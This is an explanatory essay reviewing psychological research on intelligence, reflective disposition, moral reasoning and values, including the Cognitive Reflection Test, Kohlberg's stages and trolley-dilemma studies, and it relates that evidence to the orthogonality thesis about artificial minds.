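# Does greater intelligence lead people to rethink their values? The human evidence and what it shows about artificial minds

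## What would it mean for intelligence to bring a rethinking of values?

In psychology, intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, which IQ tests measure. Values are broad and lasting priorities, such as fairness, tradition or achievement, that guide what people choose. Philosophers have long asked whether greater intelligence improves people's values, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. One side expects a very intelligent machine to examine its goals and drop the bad ones, because people do. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues along these lines. The other side holds that intelligence only serves goals. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* (If Anyone Builds It), a page from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, grants that at least some people grow kinder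 as they learn and reflect, but treats this as a fact about humans that need not hold for other minds.

Laypeople lean towards the first view. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett asked 365 British adults to imagine a person or an AI of very low intelligence suddenly becoming extremely intelligent. They told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. Participants still expected the agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, and they expected this about equally of the human and the AI. Because the study measured people's beliefs, it doesn't show whether intelligent people actually revise their values more. That question needs to be clarified before any evidence can help answer it.

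### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the second view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's thesis is that an agent of more or less any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

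Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so an agent can be fully intelligent and still want something absurd. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could be intelligent in this sense.

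The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is also a claim about what is possible. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that for any achievable goal there could be an agent that pursues it, from a strong form, that such an agent needs no extra complication or mental defect to do so. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers to pay a fortune for every paperclip. A person who accepted would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and on the strong form an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at it.

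Neither form of the thesis includes an estimate of how often intelligent agents have good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for treating a claim about mere possibility as a stronger claim, and so overstating the chance of hostile AI. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice. Evidence about people therefore bears most directly on whether intelligence tends to improve what an agent wants, a question the thesis leaves open.

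### Judgments, attitudes, values and final goals

Suppose a woman sees hens in a cramped cage and concludes that the farmer is doing wrong. Her conclusion is a moral judgment, a verdict on a particular act. She also dislikes factory farming, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of some object. As Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) write in *Attitudes and Values*, the object can be anything from a mosquito to capitalism. Social attitudes are attitudes about public matters such as immigration or the minimum wage. Her judgment and her attitude may both rest on a value, such as concern for the welfare of all living things. If she wants animals not to suffer, for no further reason, that is one of her final goals.

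These can change separately. If she learns that the hens are in the cage only for an hour while a vet treats them, she will withdraw her judgment of the farmer and keep everything else. A researcher who recorded only that judgment might call the change moral growth.

Psychologists have a fairly settled account of values. The most widely used theory is that of Schwartz (2022), who describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs are tied to emotion, apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and people rank them by importance. Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides. Benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone) lie opposite power and achievement, and the values of independence and novelty lie opposite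 security, conformity and tradition.

People differ mostly in how they rank the same values. In most countries they rate benevolence highest and power lowest, according to Hanel and colleagues, so "value change" in this literature usually means that a value has moved up or down the ranking. Philosophers have a much larger change in mind when they imagine a machine giving up making paperclips to pursue justice.

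People can also share a value and mean different things by it. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which equality matters, some described treating all children equally, others equal pay for women and men, and others abolishing racism. A person who comes to support equal pay may have started to care more about equality, or may have always cared about it and only now seen that it applies to pay.

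Final goals are harder to measure. The nearest thing in psychology is the list of "terminal values" that Milton Rokeach drew up in the 1970s. Rokeach separated 18 desirable end-states, such as self-respect and pleasure, from 18 preferable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage (Steinert 2023, *Psychology and Value*). But someone who ranks such a list reports what she believes she wants, and Bostrom observes that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are. Her belief about a goal can therefore change while the goal stays the same. By contrast, the goal itself changes in Bostrom's example of a person who does not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

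Most of the human evidence concerns judgments, attitudes and values, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. As Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the thesis allows that a superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write fine ethics papers, without caring at all about doing what is right.

Researchers do not always separate these things. *Intelligence and Moral Development (2025)*, a review of studies going back to 1941, treats moral reasoning, moral emotion and moral behaviour as parts of one subject. One study it covers used stories about stealing candy or picking on someone, and scored children's "moral motivation" by combining the feelings they attributed to the characters with the reasons they gave. A high score could reflect warmer feelings or better explanations, and only the feelings have much to do with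 what a child wants.

### Four tests for reflective revision

Rethinking one's values can be called reflective revision. It is a lasting change in a person's values that is caused by their own evaluation of those values and affects how they act. A case must pass four tests to count as reflective revision.

1. Evaluation: the person examined the value itself and asked whether it deserved its place.
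2. Change: the value changed, and not only a judgment, an attitude or the person's description of the value.
3. Cause: the evaluation produced the change.
4. Endurance: the change lasted and showed in what the person did.

People probably seldom evaluate their values. Steinert cites the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson, who liken values to truisms because people so rarely question them, and Schwartz thinks people become aware of their values mainly when a decision brings two cherished ones into conflict. Many changes in values happen without such evaluation. Steinert describes a long-term study in which people who moved from Poland to Britain came to hold values that fitted their new lives. The shift was marked, but it could have happened without the migrants weighing their old values and judging them inadequate.

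Schwartz's circle of values can help with the change test. If universalism has really become more important, benevolence should become more important too, and power less so. Experiments that shift one value do find this pattern. If one questionnaire answer changes but answers about neighbouring values don't, the change more likely reflects a new opinion about one topic than a new value.

The cause test is the hardest to pass, because people also use values to justify what they already think. Supporters of abortion access cite freedom, and opponents cite the sanctity of life. Hanel and colleagues note that such values both shape the attitude and serve to justify it afterwards. Someone who sincerely reports "I thought it over and changed my mind" may therefore have the order of events backwards. Rokeach's method for changing values is a borderline case. It confronts people with a mismatch between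 their values, self-image and behaviour, and some then adjust their values. The change may involve some evaluation, but they may also just want the discomfort to stop.

A change in values endures if it lasts and carries through into conduct, and the evidence on both is limited. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security became more important to Finnish students, but only briefly. In one experiment, people persuaded themselves to give benevolence more weight, and the effect lasted for up to a month, which is reasonably long for a laboratory study but short compared with a lifetime. As of 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the link from values through attitudes to behaviour that researchers observed directly. A study of hunting, for instance, relied on people's own reports of how often they hunted.

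Even a case that passes all four tests doesn't show what role intelligence played. We would also need to know whether more intelligent people are more likely to revise their values through reflection. Such revision might be about equally common at every level of ability, or it might depend on how inclined people are to reflect rather than how well they can do it.

### Which studies can answer

| Kind of study | Evaluation | Change | Cause | Endurance | More in more intelligent people? |
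|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time survey | Only from memory | No | No | No | Compares values across levels of ability, but not changes in them |
| Long follow-up | If researchers ask about it each time | Yes | Weakly, since other events compete | Yes, if researchers also record behaviour | Yes, if they test ability at the start |
| Experiment | Yes, researchers can prompt it | Yes | Yes | Seldom beyond weeks | Yes, if they test ability and the group is varied |
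| Case history | Often in rich detail | Yes, from letters and deeds | Plausible at best | Yes, sometimes over a lifetime | No, for want of a comparison |

Experiments are good at identifying causes because chance decides who reflects. If researchers ask a random half of their volunteers to reconsider a value and leave the other half alone, the two groups should otherwise be the same on average, so a later difference in their values is hard to explain by anything but the reflection. In a long follow-up study, people choose their own experiences. A student whose values shift at university has also left home, made new friends and got older, so it is hard to tell which of these changes caused the shift.

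Of the kinds of evidence in the table, experiments are the strongest on cause, but they seldom follow people long enough to show whether a change in values lasts. Case histories can cover a whole life but offer no comparison with less intelligent people. A single study could in principle pass every test if it measured people's intelligence, prompted a randomly chosen group to reflect, and then observed everyone's behavior for years, but it would be slow and expensive. In practice, the argument has to rest on different kinds of results that support the same conclusion.

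### Reading a correlation

Surveys usually report their results as correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes it as how well one measure can be predicted from the other. At 0 there is no linear relation. A correlation is easier to picture as a probability, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) make this conversion with a famous set of data on height. The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is about .4, so a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

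For two measures that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the probability is

P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. Take a correlation of .20 between intelligence and the importance people give to universalism (the figure is invented for the example). The arcsine of .20 is about .201; dividing by π gives .064, and adding one half gives .564. So about 56% of the people above the median on intelligence are also above the median on universalism. In a group of 1,000, that makes 282 of the brighter 500, where chance alone would give 250. With r = .07 the share is 52%, or 261 of the 500.

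The gap grows towards the extremes, though perhaps less than people would guess. A person with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, has a 66% chance of being above the median on universalism if the correlation is .20, and a 56% chance if it is .07.

Downey quotes Funder and Ozer's proposal that .30 marks a large effect in psychology, and distinguishes two standards for judging an effect's size: what is usual in a field, and what one is trying to predict or decide. A correlation of .20 is respectable by the standards of the field. For anyone deciding whether to count on intelligence to improve a person's values, it means that 44% of the more intelligent half still fall below the median on the value in question.

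## Is being intelligent the same as being inclined to reflect?

A person can reason well and still seldom question her own opinions. Psychologists therefore separate cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure, from reflective disposition, the tendency to stop, question a first answer and look for reasons against it. Reflective revision begins when someone examines a value, so if more intelligent people were also more inclined to reflect, we could expect them to rethink their values more often. But a highly intelligent person without that inclination might never examine her values, even if she could find faults in them.

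### Stanovich's three-part model

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, developed an influential account of how intelligence differs from the inclination to reflect. To illustrate the difference, suppose a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. How much does the hammer cost?

Suppose a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. How much does the hammer cost? For most people $30 comes to mind at once, but then the drill would cost $330 and the two together $360. The correct answer is $15, which makes the drill $315. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) put this problem to 4,407 people online, of whom 26% answered $15 and 67% answered $30.

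Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, attribute such errors to default answers that people fail to override. Fast, automatic processes, which Stanovich calls the autonomous mind, supply these answers. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back a default answer while working out a better one. This takes working memory, the limited store in which people keep information active while they use it. Whether people use the algorithmic mind depends on the reflective mind, which consists of their broader goals and their habits of thought, such as gathering information before making up their minds or matching their confidence to the evidence. The three "minds" are levels of control within one person.

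Someone who answers $30 may therefore be unable to do the algebra, or may be able to do it but never have doubted her answer. IQ tests measure the algorithmic mind, so they would detect only the first problem. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009), Stanovich says that rational thinking requires the capacity to override a first response, the tendency to do so, and relevant knowledge such as the rules of probability, and that intelligence tests cover only the capacity. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) point out in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that an IQ item contains no tempting wrong answer and that its instructions leave little doubt about what to do. Such an item shows whether people can use a skill on request, but not whether they would use it unasked.

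*Intelligence and Moral Development* notes that several cognitive neuroscientists question the model's line between automatic and deliberate processes. The distinction between ability and disposition is older than that debate and doesn't depend on it. There is also some disagreement about what the terms mean. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, call rationality a hallmark of intelligent behavior and define it as both the disposition and the ability to think analytically. In that usage, intelligent behavior involves reflection more or less by definition. If intelligence means what IQ tests measure, whether it is the same as being inclined to reflect remains an open question.

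### Evaluating one's own desires

Stanovich's theory covers both checking a sum and asking whether one wants the right things, though these are very different. He describes instrumental rationality as acting to get what one most wants with the resources one has. This takes the desires as given, much as Bostrom's notion of intelligence does. But Stanovich also told Visser that being rational means "adopting appropriate goals", which requires some way to judge one's goals.

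*Stanovich on CEV*, a forum post, reproduces several pages of Stanovich's book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* on how people rethink their values. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer.) Stanovich's answer is that people have preferences about their preferences. A smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking may also wish he didn't have that preference. This wish is a second-order preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a creature without such preferences a "wanton", meaning that it does not care what it wants. He had animals and babies in mind, but by his definition a wanton could also be a superb planner.

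Stanovich's smoker, John, wants to smoke but wishes he didn't. If, on further thought, the wish outweighs the desire, he is more likely to see his doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he finds that he cares more about smoking, the wish may fade instead, so reflection can leave the original desire in place.

A higher-order preference isn't always the better one. Stanovich borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others, and may be standing on a rotten one. In the same way, a man might judge his sympathy for strangers by a harsh ideal he has absorbed from those around him, and train himself out of that sympathy.

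A person also needs a motive to examine her desires. Stanovich proposes a "master rationality motive", the desire to act in accordance with good reasons. If this motive is strong in someone and she can find no good reason for something she wants, she has an incentive to stop wanting it. Because it is a motive and not a skill, algorithmic capacity does not guarantee it. Stanovich and Toplak measure it with statements such as "I like to think that my actions are motivated by sound reasons", but people can agree with that without ever having questioned a goal. A reader of the forum post raised a similar problem about second-order preferences. A smoker who says he would rather not want to smoke may only believe that this is a good thing to think.

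### Is the CRT more than a mathematics test?

The drill problem is a variant of the bat-and-ball problem, the best-known item in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The psychologist Shane Frederick published the test in 2005 and chose items that bring a tempting wrong answer to mind. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, report that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Those students could presumably do the algebra, so their errors look like failures to check. But the items also require mathematics, and several psychologists have argued that this alone explains what the test predicts.

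Meyer and colleagues tried to settle the matter by adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together. The team included Frederick as well as Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued that the CRT was only a mathematics test. Participants took an eight-item CRT and eight mathematics questions of similar difficulty without a strong lure. They also answered questions about four other things:

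- beliefs, including evolution, religion, the paranormal and whether certain meaningless sentences were profound;
- preferences about taking risks and waiting for larger rewards;
- trick questions that needed little or no mathematics;
- plain arithmetic.

The CRT and the mathematics test correlated at .75. Short tests are imprecise, which weakens the correlation between them, and correcting for this raises it to .88. Even at .75, about 77% of people who score above the median on one test also do so on the other. Yet the CRT predicted beliefs and preferences better than the mathematics test did.

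The first two columns of numbers below show how strongly each test predicts an outcome among people with equal scores on the other test.

| Outcome | Mathematics test | CRT | CRT, first answers | CRT, after a second chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | .51 | .22 | .11 | .55 |
| Beliefs | .17 | .29 | .21 | .23 |
| Preferences | .09 | .23 | .28 | .02 |
| Trick questions | .12 | .46 | .48 | .08 |

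The last two columns come from a step near the end of the study, when participants learned which items they had got wrong and had an unexpected chance to correct them. They no longer had to notice their own mistakes, so any remaining errors were more likely to reflect weak mathematics. If the CRT predicts other things because it measures mathematical skill, the revised scores should predict them at least as well as the original ones. The revised scores should do worse if the CRT's predictive power comes from measuring the habit of checking.

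For preferences and trick questions they did much worse, which supports Frederick's view. However, Meyer and colleagues scored preferences by counting the choices that high CRT scorers had favored in earlier research, so the scoring may have favored the CRT. For beliefs, the second chance made no overall difference. That complicates the case for reflection, because beliefs, which included religion, are the outcome closest to values. Another analysis in the study does favor reflection. When Meyer and colleagues used the trick questions, the CRT and the mathematics test together to predict beliefs, only the trick questions still predicted them. But the researchers acknowledge that their strongest claims rely heavily on corrections for measurement error.

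The second chance also showed how much ability matters. The average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes even though they knew which answers were wrong. Some may not have bothered to try again, but many probably couldn't find the answer.

*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) reports a correlation of .62 between a seven-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and a short intelligence test among 249 people in Cologne, most of them students. With a correlation of that size, about 71% of people in the top half on the intelligence test would also be in the top half on the CRT.

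Glöckner and Jekel found little sign that high scorers on the CRT spend longer on the items or describe themselves as more careful people, as one would expect if they did well because they stop and think. Scores correlated only .08 with time spent on the test and .05 with prudence, a personality trait that involves deliberating and restraining impulses. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the same was true for diligence and perfectionism. In a separate task, participants used several forecasts to choose between stocks, and high scorers chose better without taking longer. They seem to have used the same kind of reasoning as everyone else, but more efficiently and consistently.

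These results don't rule out a reflective disposition. A quick thinker can check an answer quickly, and people may misjudge how prudent they are. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* also raises the possibility that the items do require people to overcome an intuition, but that the test predicts other things because it also picks up other dispositions. A high CRT score is therefore good evidence of ability and weaker evidence of a habit of reflection.

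### Asking people how they think

Questionnaires can measure the inclination to reflect without testing mathematics. Scales of "need for cognition" measure how far people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Scales of actively open-minded thinking measure willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change it. These traits differ, since a person can love puzzles and never doubt her politics. Stanovich and Toplak removed statements about enjoying mind-twisters from their open-mindedness scale because those statements fitted need for cognition better. Typical statements on their scale are that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs and that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, which is scored in reverse.

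Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on this scale correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, which range from probabilistic reasoning to avoiding overconfidence. For 17 of the 20, the scale improved prediction even after they took cognitive ability into account. That would be hard to explain if the disposition to reflect were the same thing as cognitive ability.

The scale has had several problems, one of which matters a good deal for research on values. Early versions lowered people's scores if they agreed with a statement about looking to religious authorities for moral decisions, but included no matching statement about secular authorities. Other items asked whether people would revise a "belief" in light of evidence. Stanovich and Toplak think religious participants took the word to mean their faith, while secular ones thought of something easier to give up.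 When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. Anyone who used the older scales to show that reflective people hold more secular values would have been partly measuring the same thing twice. High scorers are also no less one-sided than others in defending their own opinions, although open-mindedness should protect against that.

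People also differ in how much they care about being rational. In *Epistemic values and the Big Five*, Ståhl and Turner (2021) describe a scale on which people rate how important it is to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. In earlier studies they review, more able people were less likely to believe in the paranormal or in conspiracy theories, and this link was stronger among those who valued rationality. Ståhl and Turner interpret this to mean that ability improves a person's conclusions when she wants the truth, and otherwise goes unused or helps her confirm what she already thinks. The evidence is mostly correlational, though in one line of experiments, drawing people's attention to the goal of being rational also strengthened the link between ability and disbelief in the supernatural.

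On this reading, the inclination to reflect is partly a value. If this is also true when people reflect on their values, a person has to care about good reasons before her intelligence will lead her to revise her other values.

### Wise reasoning

Research on wisdom, much of it by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues, looks at how people think about quarrels and other difficulties in their lives. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* lists four features of wise reasoning: recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, expecting that circumstances may change, considering other people's viewpoints, and looking for a way to reconcile them. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* describes a common questionnaire that measures similar features, along with whether people view a conflict as an outside observer would.

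Intelligence helps to some extent. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* tested about 200 adults on fluid ability (skill at solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized ability (which draws on acquired knowledge). People with higher crystallized ability reasoned more wisely about conflicts, even after accounting for their fluid ability, education, gender and how much they wrote. This may mean that what people have learned matters here as well as how well they handle new problems.

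Wise reasoning is also only moderately stable. Scores on the questionnaire correlated .48 with scores from two years before, and how wisely people reason varies from one day's problems to the next. *Why Critical Thinking Can and Often Does Fail Us*, a theoretical paper, argues that intelligence can even work against careful thought. It suggests that intelligent people who overestimate what they know may trust their intuitions instead of analyzing the problem, while those who recognize their own ignorance will think harder.

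Wisdom is weaker evidence that reflection improves values than it may appear, because wisdom can be defined to include good aims. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes a model that Grossmann and colleagues developed from a survey of wisdom researchers. It combines ways of thinking, such as balancing viewpoints, with moral aspirations. Under such a definition, finding that wise people have good aims does not show that reflection improved those aims.

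### Checking answers and questioning ends

How closely intelligence is related to the inclination to reflect depends on the measure. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) overlaps heavily with intelligence. Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and many tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Even at .35, about 39% of people with above-median intelligence would score below the median on the task. More intelligent people are therefore more likely to check their thinking, or at least to reach the answers that checking would produce, but exceptions are common.

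These correlations all concern something narrower than rethinking values. Every CRT item has a correct answer, and a person who finds it has tested her first thought against a standard she already accepts. To question her goals, she would have to doubt that standard. An embezzler who checks her figures carefully might do very well on the CRT without questioning whether she should steal. The items on the open-mindedness scale are mainly about opinions and evidence, and a person can reason wisely about a quarrel without asking whether her goal in it was worthwhile.

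## Do more intelligent people reason differently about morality or hold different values?

Psychologists have compared the moral views of more and less intelligent people since at least 1941. They have looked at how people justify moral judgments, what they choose when every option does harm, which values and political opinions they hold, and whether they vote or give to charity. More intelligent people differ from others on many of these measures, though usually only slightly and not always in a direction one might call better.

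### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife if he can't afford to buy it. Kohlberg was less interested in their answers than in their reasons, which he sorted into six stages grouped into three levels.

- **Preconventional:** an act is right if it avoids punishment (stage 1) or serves one's interests in a fair exchange (stage 2).
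- **Conventional:** an act is right if the people around one would approve of it (stage 3) or if it upholds law and order (stage 4).
- **Postconventional:** an act is right if it respects rights and agreements that any fair society would recognize (stage 5) or follows universal principles (stage 6).

Kohlberg believed that people move through the stages in order and that each stage takes more complex thinking than the one before. If so, intelligence should help people reach the later stages.

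His method was a long interview, which favors people who talk well. The psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) as an alternative. People read a dilemma like Heinz's, then rate and rank a prewritten list of considerations. Their score reflects how much weight they give to the postconventional ones. *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) explains that the interview measures the highest level of understanding a person can put into words, whereas the DIT measures the beginnings of understanding, which are largely intuitive.

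DIT scores rise with education. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) revised the test in *DIT2* and checked that it could distinguish groups of different ages and levels of schooling, from ninth graders upwards. In *Relation of Moral Judgment Development to Formal Education*, Rest and Thoma (1985) followed young people after high school and found that scores kept rising among those who got more college education and levelled off among those who got less. DIT scores also correlate with scores on tests of ability and achievement, mostly at around .20 to .50. At those correlations, between 56% and 67% of people in the top half on one of these tests would also be in the top half on the DIT.

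Studies of gifted pupils give less consistent results. Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder (2005), in *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students*, compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students. The gifted group did better on moral judgment despite having had less schooling, so years of education can't fully explain differences in moral judgment. But Darcia Narvaez found in 1993 that although pupils of high academic ability tended to score higher on the DIT, ability did not consistently predict their scores. Age can also matter more than intelligence. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes a 1956 study in which older children of average intelligence outscored younger children of high intelligence on two of four parts of a moral judgment test.

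Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, found no link. They gave an intelligence test to 129 German children aged six to eight, who also judged the stories about candy and bullying mentioned earlier. The more intelligent children gave no better reasons for their answers and attributed no stronger moral feelings to the characters. A sample of that size could easily miss a correlation below about .17, but the result is hard to reconcile with the strong relationship Kohlberg's theory might predict. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that their stories were closer to children's lives than the dilemmas in earlier research, and that findings about adolescents and adults may not extend to young children.

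The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* severely criticizes this whole literature, mainly because researchers treat giftedness as if it were intelligence. Schools often choose gifted pupils by teachers' nominations or grades, which also depend on diligence, good behavior and parents. In one Spanish study of 44 children, an unspecified "professional" judged who had high ability without using a standard intelligence test. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, also note that some studies define giftedness by an IQ of 130 or more and others by school performance. They found no stable set of non-cognitive traits that distinguishes gifted children from others.

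The review objects to convenience samples too. Narvaez's pupils came from one private and one public suburban school, and she called them a highly selected group. The review also criticizes Beißert and Hasselhorn's study because their intelligence test covered only inductive reasoning and they interviewed some children at home and others at school.

Even a sound correlation between intelligence and DIT scores wouldn't establish what the scores measure. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983), in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*, asked students with moderate or right-wing views to retake the test as a left-wing radical would, and their scores rose. The students evidently already understood postconventional reasons but had ranked other reasons higher because they agreed more with those. A low score can therefore reflect someone's political views, and a high score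 may show only that they recognize arguments that sound advanced.

People can also behave well for reasons that have little to do with values. A. E. Wiggam reported in 1941 that more intelligent children were more honest, and explained that brilliant children behave well because they see that doing so promises the best consequences. On that account, bright children are just better planners, and their intelligence would give them no reason not to cheat if they found a safe way to do it.

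### Sacrificial dilemmas

Much of the more recent research uses trolley problems. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Sacrificing the one person is the consequentialist answer, which psychologists also call utilitarian, because consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. Refusing is the deontological answer, because deontology puts duties and rights first.

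In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, a quick emotional reaction against doing harm favors the deontological answer, and slower reasoning about harms and benefits favors the consequentialist one. If that is right, we might expect people who reason better to choose the sacrifice more often.

Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested this with actual measures of ability, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), with uneven results. Bostyn and colleagues list correlations between the CRT and consequentialist judgment of .39 among 41 people, .15 among 269, .00 among 246 and .08 among 316. The average weighted by sample size is about .09, and the only large correlation comes from the smallest sample.

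Bostyn and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 675 people. Two groups of Belgian students had 12 minutes to work on 45 logic problems, and a group of North American adults took a ten-word vocabulary test. Everyone then judged a series of moral dilemmas. Across the three studies, there was almost no correlation between cognitive ability and consequentialist judgment (r = −.02).

A correlation near zero may mean only that a study was too small to detect a link, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 7.2 in favor of no link over the positive link they had expected. A reader who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no link at about 88%. The Bayes factor depends on how large a link one expected, and under other reasonable assumptions it ranged from 2.7 to almost 200. All of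 these values favored no link, though a very weak one remains possible. The results of the three studies also differed more than chance would usually produce, which is a reason to treat their average with some caution.

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that if deliberation does lead people to consequentialist answers, their motivation to think matters, not their ability. This would fit the distinction between cognitive ability and reflective disposition, but they reached it by elimination, without measuring motivation. Much of the earlier evidence also rests on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which overlaps heavily with intelligence.

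Other researchers have found that ability does matter. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, report eight studies in which people with better reasoning ability and a more deliberative style leaned towards utilitarian answers. These people were no less concerned about doing harm. Patil and colleagues established this using process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm achieves too little to be worth it, such as torturing someone to stop him from vandalizing a bus stop. Anyone who accepts harm there is probably not weighing outcomes. One of Bostyn's three studies used the same method, so the method alone doesn't explain why the two teams disagree. The disagreement more likely comes from what each team counted as reasoning, since Patil and colleagues looked at thinking style as well as ability.

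*Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) gives a reason to expect such conflicts. The study separated reflection problems that need arithmetic from ones that need only logic. People who did well on the arithmetic problems were more inclined to give utilitarian answers. People who did well on the logical problems were more inclined both to weigh outcomes and to reject harm, and these two inclinations favor opposite answers in an ordinary trolley problem. Results from the original CRT may therefore show the effect of a tendency to count rather than the effect of reflection in general.

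### Separating consequences from norms

A more basic flaw in the usual trolley problem is that it doesn't separate greater concern for the greater good from less reluctance to kill, because anyone who accepts the good outcome has to accept the harm as well. People high in psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and a lack of remorse, choose the sacrifice more often than others, probably because they mind killing less and not because they care more about the greater good. The consequentialist answer also normally requires doing something, so a person who dislikes intervening in anything will look like a principled defender of rights.

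The CNI model deals with both problems. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies that used it, with 16,532 participants. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director could stop a virus by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her because she has an immune deficiency. The virus is deadly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, where the medicine does more harm than good. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director lets her travel home for treatment, which risks spreading either the deadly virus or the cramps. A moral norm forbids giving the medicine and requires helping the student get home.

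The model treats a person's answers as the result of three steps. With probability C, she chooses whatever has the better consequences. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability N. If she does neither, she declines to act with probability I and otherwise acts. The table shows what the model predicts for the invented probabilities C = .30, N = .40 and I = .50.

| Version | Probability of acting | Result |
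|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | .51 |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | .21 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | .79 |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | .49 |

Changing the consequences moves the result by C, or .30, and changing the norm moves it by (1−C)N, or .28. Researchers estimate the three values by finding the ones that best fit people's actual answers.

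On this model, people high in psychopathy no longer look like utilitarians. Psychopathy correlates at −.45 with sensitivity to norms and at −.15 with sensitivity to consequences.

The results for reflection are mixed. In a Polish sample, people with high CRT scores were more sensitive to consequences. In American samples, people who enjoy effortful thinking were more sensitive to norms. When Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies, including experiments that put people under time pressure or distracted them, reflection was associated with slightly greater sensitivity to consequences (r = .08) and to norms (r = .12). Both correlations are tiny. Even at .12, only about 54% of the more reflective half of people would be above the median in sensitivity to norms.

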